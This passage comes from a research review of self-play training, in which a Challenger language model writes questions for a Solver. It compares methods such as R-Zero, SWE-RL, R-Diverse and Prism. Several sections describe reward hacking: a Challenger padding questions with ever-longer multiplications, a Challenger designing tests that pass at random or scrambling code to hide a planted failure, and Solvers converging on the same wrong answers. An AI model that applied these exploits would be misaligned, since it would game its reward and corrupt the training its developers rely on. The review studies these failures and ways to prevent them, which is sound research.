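Here p is the agreement share, and v is 1 if the question is well formed, answerable from the image alone and consistent with the skill it is supposed to test, and 0 otherwise. The bonus b is for skills that recent questions have neglected, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. A question enters the training set only if v = 1 and its majority answer passes a separate check.

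The current Solver makes both judgements, so the method needs no additional model. But a Solver that misses the two meanings of "unique" when answering may also miss them when judging. Because the reward adds the validity score instead of multiplying by it, an easy question with unanimous answers still earns λ₁.

RISE raised the average over seven benchmarks from 48.2 to 52.3 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 53.4 to 57.4 on Qwen3-VL-8B. The validity score may account for only part of these gains, because RISE also alternates more often between training the two roles and balances the training set across six skills.

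### One task that never runs out

A Challenger can also earn the reward indefinitely with valid questions of a single kind. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "tunnel-vision" strategy and gives the example of long multiplication, where the Challenger makes the numbers longer as the Solver improves.

A rough calculation shows how the Challenger could keep the Solver's success rate near half by asking it to multiply longer numbers. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by hand takes n² single-digit products. If the Solver gets each product right 99% of the time, and any error makes the answer wrong, it succeeds on 53% of eight-digit multiplications. If training raises its accuracy on each product to 99.9%, the Challenger can bring the success rate back to about half with 26-digit numbers. At 99.99%, the Challenger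 needs 83-digit numbers.

All of these questions have correct answers, and the Solver's mistakes will mostly differ, so the questions pass both an agreement filter and a validity check. The Solver gets better at multiplication, but the Challenger earns no extra uncertainty reward for moving on to geometry or probability.

R-Zero's repetition penalty would probably catch a batch full of bare multiplications, but the Challenger can do the same thing with more varied wording by combining several problems into one question whose answer is their total. If the Solver gets one restaurant bill right 87% of the time, it will get five bills all right about 50% of the time. Once it gets each bill right 95% of the time, the Challenger can use 13 bills to bring the success rate back to about 50%.

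Yu and colleagues observed something similar in R-Zero, whose questions became excessively long during training. They conclude that the questions got harder mainly because of their length rather than a need for deeper reasoning, and they call this reward hacking. But they didn't compare long and short versions of the same problem, so they can't rule out that some of the long questions also needed more reasoning.

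Wei and colleagues also describe strategies that would work even if the Solver could master any ordinary task. In their system, one model plants bugs in real software projects and then tries to repair them. As Challenger, it supplies the tests that decide whether a repair is correct. If s is the share of eight repair attempts that pass every test, the Challenger earns

- −1 if the bug fails a set of automatic checks,
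- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

One success in eight attempts earns 0.775, the highest possible reward. As with Absolute Zero, the best target is somewhat higher because the reward depends on a random sample of attempts. It is about a 20% chance of success per attempt.

The Challenger could guarantee that rate by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the Solver does. Requiring repeatable tests wouldn't prevent this, because a test could calculate a number from the text of the repaired code and pass or fail on that basis. Each repair would then get a fixed but arbitrary result. If the original code has to pass, the Challenger could add an exception for it. If people set the tests in advance, the Challenger could put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the rest of the code until the Solver can't find the cause.

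R-Zero's Challenger has less freedom because it writes only the question. The closest equivalent is "choose heads or tails", which splits the Solver's answers at first. But the majority-vote reward would train the Solver to choose the same side every time, and the question would stop earning a reward. The Challenger needs some control over the grading to keep the results random.

These strategies are theoretical. Wei and colleagues don't report that their model found any of them, and they doubt that even a superintelligent Challenger would find them without knowing how its training works. Their model improved by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two sets of real software problems.

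When simply asked to add a bug, the model made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It did better when told to delete large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. The automatic checks also rule out padding a bug with changes to files that don't contribute to it. For each file the Challenger changed, a program restores the original version of that file alone and confirms that at least one failing test now passes.

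When Wei and colleagues dropped the reward for difficulty and rewarded the Challenger only for passing the checks, the Solver did almost as well. They suspect that a single noisy success rate gives the Challenger little information about which bugs to write. If so, the noise may also make it harder for the Challenger to learn an exploit. They recommend basing the tasks on large and varied collections of real code, and stopping training before the Challenger has moved far from its original instructions.

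### New wording for old skills

Three of the generated questions in *R-Diverse* ask how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" so that no two vowels are adjacent. One begins "Find the number of ways", another "How many ways can you", and the third "How many ways are there". Other questions keep the method and change only the numbers. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares wording within a single batch, so it can miss paraphrases and doesn't detect repeats from earlier rounds.

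The uncertainty reward alone may not stop the Challenger from repeating the same kinds of question. Once the Solver masters a skill, its answers are unanimous and the Challenger earns no reward. But each round of Solver training is short and may leave many skills half learned, so the Challenger can keep earning rewards for questions that test them.

*R-Diverse* measures this by having GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in R-Diverse. These figures probably overstate repetition in both systems, because GPT-4o was told to count any two questions that need the same technique as duplicates and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt. The opposite trends are more informative than the percentages themselves.

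R-Diverse compares the methods that solve the questions instead of their wording. A coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turns each question into a short Python function that solves it, with the numbers as inputs and neutral variable names such as x and y. A puzzle about the legs of chickens and rabbits therefore becomes almost the same function as one about the wheels of cars and motorcycles. Another model converts each function into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that R-Diverse can calculate how similar two functions are.

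The program stores these embeddings from round to round. Let M be a new question's similarity to its closest match in the store, and A its average similarity to everything there. The Challenger loses

0.5 × max(0, M − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, A − 0.25).

A question with M = 0.9 and A = 0.45 loses 0.3, which is a lot when the uncertainty reward in this version can't exceed 0.5. A further penalty discourages similar methods within a batch. The Solver also practises on earlier questions, which make up 30% of its training set, so it doesn't forget old skills.

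| Maths average | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| R-Zero, three rounds | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| R-Zero, five rounds | 42.9 | 53.1 |
| R-Diverse, three rounds | 50.7 | 55.4 |
| R-Diverse, five rounds | 52.6 | 56.5 |

R-Diverse improved in every round, while R-Zero had lost almost all of its gain on the smaller model by the fifth round. On that model, removing the memory of earlier rounds lowered R-Diverse's final score by 3.0 points, and comparing questions by wording instead of by method lowered it by 2.1. This is fairly good evidence that hidden repetition contributes to R-Zero's decline.

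But varied questions can still be invalid. The coding model is instructed to guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous or flawed question, so it turns the puzzle about 20 houses into an ordinary function, and the comparison doesn't reveal the defect.

In *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, Mishra (2026) measured topics instead of methods. Curriculum collapse occurs when the Challenger's questions narrow to a small part of the subject. Mishra used embeddings to sort about 12,500 problems from the MATH training set into 128 clusters, then assigned each generated question to the nearest cluster.

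| Challenger | Clusters with at least one question | Share of questions in the ten largest clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 89 | 61.2% |
| R-Zero | 65 | 79.5% |
| Prism (Mishra's method) | 107 | 42.4% |

R-Zero's training made the questions less varied than the untrained model's. The largest cluster of R-Zero's questions had 951, almost all about whether one polynomial divides another. One of the printed examples asks for the smallest positive n such that xⁿ + 1 is divisible by x² + x + 1. No such n exists, because x³ equals 1 at any root of x² + x + 1, so the powers of x repeat in a cycle that never includes −1.

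Prism multiplies the reward for difficulty by

1 + 5 · e^(−n/m),

where n is a running count of the questions in this cluster and m is the average count over all clusters. This multiplies the reward by 6 for an unvisited cluster, by 2.8 for an average one and by only 1.03 for one with five times the average count. The counts carry over from one round to the next.

Mishra reports higher scores than R-Zero's on all seven maths benchmarks, including 61.3 against 57.3 on AMC and 81.0 against 79.6 on MATH-500. But the comparison has problems. Mishra describes the R-Zero scores as coming from a new run, but five of the seven match the R-Zero scores in *R-Diverse* to the hundredth of a point. Prism also aims for 75% agreement instead of 50%, which could improve the labels. Its results also varied with the weight of the variety bonus, with MATH-500 scores of 78.3, 79.8, 81.0 and 78.8 at weights of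 1, 3, 5 and 8. On 500 problems, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

The evidence for the narrowing itself is better. Mishra measured variety with the same clusters that Prism's reward uses, which favours Prism. This bias doesn't affect the drop from 89 to 65, because neither the untrained model nor R-Zero was trained on those clusters.

### A gate that runs every program

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng et al., 2026) tested whether the choice of questions matters more than the reward. It varied the rewards separately from the data gate, the filter that determines which of the Challenger's questions the Solver may train on. One Qwen3-4B model played both roles for up to 700 steps.

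In the coding task, the Challenger writes a Python function and an input, and the Solver predicts the printed output. The gate runs each program twice and accepts a program only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, any response in a readable format enters the training pool.

The other task uses a small artificial language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, 3), y) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is 4. Every valid expression has exactly one answer, and the model can't have learned the language before. The gate here rejects expressions that cause errors, such as division by zero.

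The Solver earns a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other rollouts. In the second case, an answer that 8 of 16 rollouts give earns 0.5. Less common answers also earn something, unlike with a majority-vote reward. The Challenger's reward is 1 minus the Solver's success rate over eight attempts. The program checks each attempt against either the true output or the output that the Challenger stated.

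| Challenger's reference | Solver's reward | Gate | Coding accuracy | Artificial-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True output | True output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Stated output | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True output | True output | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Stated output | True output | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
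| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Stated output | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the gate on, rewarding agreement produced about 93% of the coding gain that true answers did. Without the gate, accuracy fell below 0.01 under every combination of rewards. Those models also collapsed on two other tests, writing code and working out a program's input from its output.

Pu and colleagues found two causes of failure. Solvers rewarded for agreement learned to give the same wrong answers. Within about 200 steps, their average reward was almost 1 while their true accuracy was almost 0. Solvers rewarded for predicting the true output failed because the Challenger wrote programs whose output changes between runs, so a correct prediction for one run can be wrong for the next. For instance, Python can print the items of a set in a different order each time the program runs.

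Pu and colleagues say in their abstract that no reward was enough without the gate. That is true of the coding task, but in the artificial language, Solvers rewarded for true outputs stayed near their starting accuracy. The language can't produce an output that varies, which made the gate partly unnecessary. The test had only 150 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about 8 points. The gains in this task are therefore uncertain, but the falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large to be chance.

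They also conclude that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, which is probably too strong. He and colleagues trained models on well-formed problems written by people, which this kind of gate should accept, and the models still collapsed under majority-vote rewards. Although a gate can keep unanswerable questions from speeding up a collapse, a Solver can still learn to repeat one wrong answer to good questions.

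With the gate off and the Solver rewarded for agreement, the coding run surprisingly collapsed faster when the Challenger's reward used true outputs. Pu and colleagues attribute this to the Challenger writing cleaner, better-structured programs, on which the Solver's answers can converge more easily, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The effect may not be general, because in the artificial language the Solver ended up better when the Challenger's reward used true outputs (0.38 against 0.18).

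### How many bad programs can the gate let in?

Pu and colleagues then let the gate accept a fixed share of the programs it would normally reject. They did this on the coding task, and neither reward used true outputs.

| Share of rejected programs let in | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.674 |
| 5% | 0.668 |
| 20% | 0.651 |
| 40% | 0.004 |

A leak of 5% barely changed accuracy, but the gap between the Solver's reward and its accuracy on the training questions rose from 0.16 to 0.44. That gap could serve as an early warning, although calculating it requires the true answers. An average over several kinds of test would have given a later warning, because at a 40% leak it was still slightly above its starting value, even though accuracy on the training task had collapsed.

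The leak rate is the share of bad programs that are accepted. When the Challenger writes mostly bad programs, even a small leak can make them a large share of the training pool. If only 10 of every 100 programs deserve to pass, a 5% leak adds 4.5 of the other 90, and almost a third of the accepted programs are bad.

Rad and colleagues analyze noisy rewards on fixed questions and predict improvement as long as their measure J is above zero. Pu and colleagues calculate J for the gate as 1 minus the leak rate, which gives 0.6 at the point where accuracy had collapsed. They suggest that self-play tolerates less noise because bad programs also influence what the Challenger writes next. That is plausible, but Rad and colleagues' J describes errors in the reward, not in the choice of questions, so the two thresholds aren't directly comparable.

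In another test, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then leaked 5%. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, but at step 500 it was 0.481, compared with 0.686 in the strict run. This is hard to explain, because a 5% leak from the start had done almost no harm. The difference may be partly due to chance variation between runs.

The results don't transfer directly to R-Zero. Pu and colleagues' Challenger earns the most when the Solver always fails, so its ideal question is a program with an unpredictable output. R-Zero's reward falls again when the Solver's answers vary widely, and its filter rejects most such questions. That may be one reason R-Zero declines slowly without a validity gate, while these coding runs fell almost to zero.

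The gate also can't detect every useless question. A program that multiplies two 83-digit numbers gives the same output twice, and so does a copy of last week's program. The gate can't check a word problem like the restaurant bill, because there is no program to run. Even with a strict gate, progress eventually stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the Challenger's responses entered the pool, mainly because the others were the wrong difficulty for the Solver.

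### Checks for questions that no program can run

Without a program to run, a system can either look only at the Solver's answers or bring in outside information about the questions. The gains in the table are in percentage points. Where there are two figures, the first is for the smaller model.

| System | Check on the questions | Outside information | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero | Agreement filter | None | 1.7 in maths and 4.5 in general reasoning, compared with no filter |
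| RISE | The Solver judges validity | Unlabelled images | 4.1 and 4.0 over the untrained models |
| SPICE | Question and answer come from a document | 20,000 documents | 3.2 and 1.7 over R-Zero |
| R-Few | Human examples in the Challenger's prompt | About 11,600 human questions | 2.5 and 3.0 over R-Zero |
| D²Evo | A human example of medium difficulty in the prompt | Labelled human questions and GPT-5.2 | 4.4 and 4.9 in maths over R-Zero |

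In SPICE, the Challenger reads a passage from a document and writes a question about it whose answer is in the text. The Solver has to answer without seeing the passage. This makes unanswerable questions less likely and new topics easier to find. The gains in the table come from Yu and colleagues, who took SPICE's scores from its original report and ran R-Zero themselves. Fan and colleagues, whose own system DARC also uses documents for its labels, reran SPICE and found that its advantage over R-Zero was smaller and almost disappeared on the larger model.

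R-Few, Yu and colleagues' method, uses human questions to keep the Challenger from drifting. Each prompt includes zero to five random examples from a small collection of these questions. When a prompt has no examples, the Challenger works as in R-Zero. The length and variety of R-Few's questions stayed stable, whereas R-Zero's variety score fell from 35 to below 20 in 50 steps. R-Zero's score rose later, but only as its questions got longer, because the score counts different pairs of neighbouring words and longer texts contain more of them.

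With only about 2,300 human questions, R-Few beat R-Zero by 1.7 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.4 on the 8-billion-parameter one. With about 11,600, the larger model averaged 56.7, slightly above the 56.0 of General-Reasoner, which trained on the full collection of 232,000. But the Solver also trains on the human questions, with extra weight. Yu and colleagues report no test in which only the Challenger uses them, so some of the gain may come from training the Solver on them directly.

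D²Evo chooses its examples to suit the Solver. In each round, the Solver attempts about 7,000 labelled questions 32 times each, and those of medium difficulty serve as examples for generating new ones. Zhang and colleagues report using fewer than 2,000 real questions, but that figure covers only the questions they trained on, and selecting them required labels for the whole pool. The 4-billion-parameter model reached a maths average of 51.4, compared with 49.3 after ordinary training on 19,000 labelled questions. GPT-5.2 also checked the majority answers, so the improvement may not come from the human examples alone.

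Another option is a guide model, which Bailey and colleagues proposed in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026). As Pu and colleagues describe it, the guide scores the Challenger's problems for relevance, and that score influences training. A low score doesn't necessarily exclude a problem, whereas failing a gate does. The guide could help with tunnel vision, because it can give a low score to an 83-digit multiplication even though the problem is valid. But it may share the Challenger's blind spots if the same model plays both roles. Pu and colleagues suggest combining a guide with a gate but didn't test this.

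Most of these systems add correct answers along with better questions, so we can't tell from their scores how much the questions alone contribute. The cleanest comparison is still in *Questioning the Questions*, where repairing R-Zero's invalid questions improved the Solver, but the repairs required a much stronger model.

### Does self-play need new information?

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that all of this has a common cause, which is that a model writing its own questions can produce unlimited text without giving itself more to learn. They say that lasting improvement requires each round's data to contain more learnable information, meaning patterns that this particular model can still pick up and reuse.

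They estimate this quantity by training a model on the generated data and adding up, over every token,

prediction error when first seen − prediction error after training.

Unless the model memorises them, random digits score close to zero because they stay unpredictable. Very easy text also scores close to zero because the model predicts it well from the start. Liu and colleagues note that Absolute Zero's Challenger tended to write programs that return their input. These programs would pass an execution gate, but a Solver soon has nothing left to learn from them.

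In small experiments on Absolute Zero's coding tasks, stronger Challengers wrote data with more learnable information. Tasks that ask for a program, given examples of its inputs and outputs, contained more of this information than tasks that ask for an input or an output. During self-play, the amount fluctuated instead of rising steadily. Liu and colleagues conclude that a better reward won't be enough. They recommend improving the Challenger and the grader along with the Solver, and giving the model more capacity or reasoning time as the tasks become richer. They also recommend having the system search for outside material that suits its current weaknesses.

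AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became superhuman at chess with only the rules as input. Liu and colleagues accept that computation can turn what a model already contains into new skill. But the rules of chess determine who won, whereas a majority vote can be wrong. A closed system is also limited in what it can discover. Wei and colleagues point out that a person with only a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python, but not the knowledge that programmers have built into real software.

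The experiments support the diagnosis better than the remedy. Liu and colleagues didn't show that increasing learnable information makes a Solver more accurate, and they acknowledge that their measure is new and not yet widely validated. They also caution that some learnable patterns are useless for the task. One example would be the habit of assuming a 20% tip, which a Solver can pick up from restaurant bills that leave the tip out.
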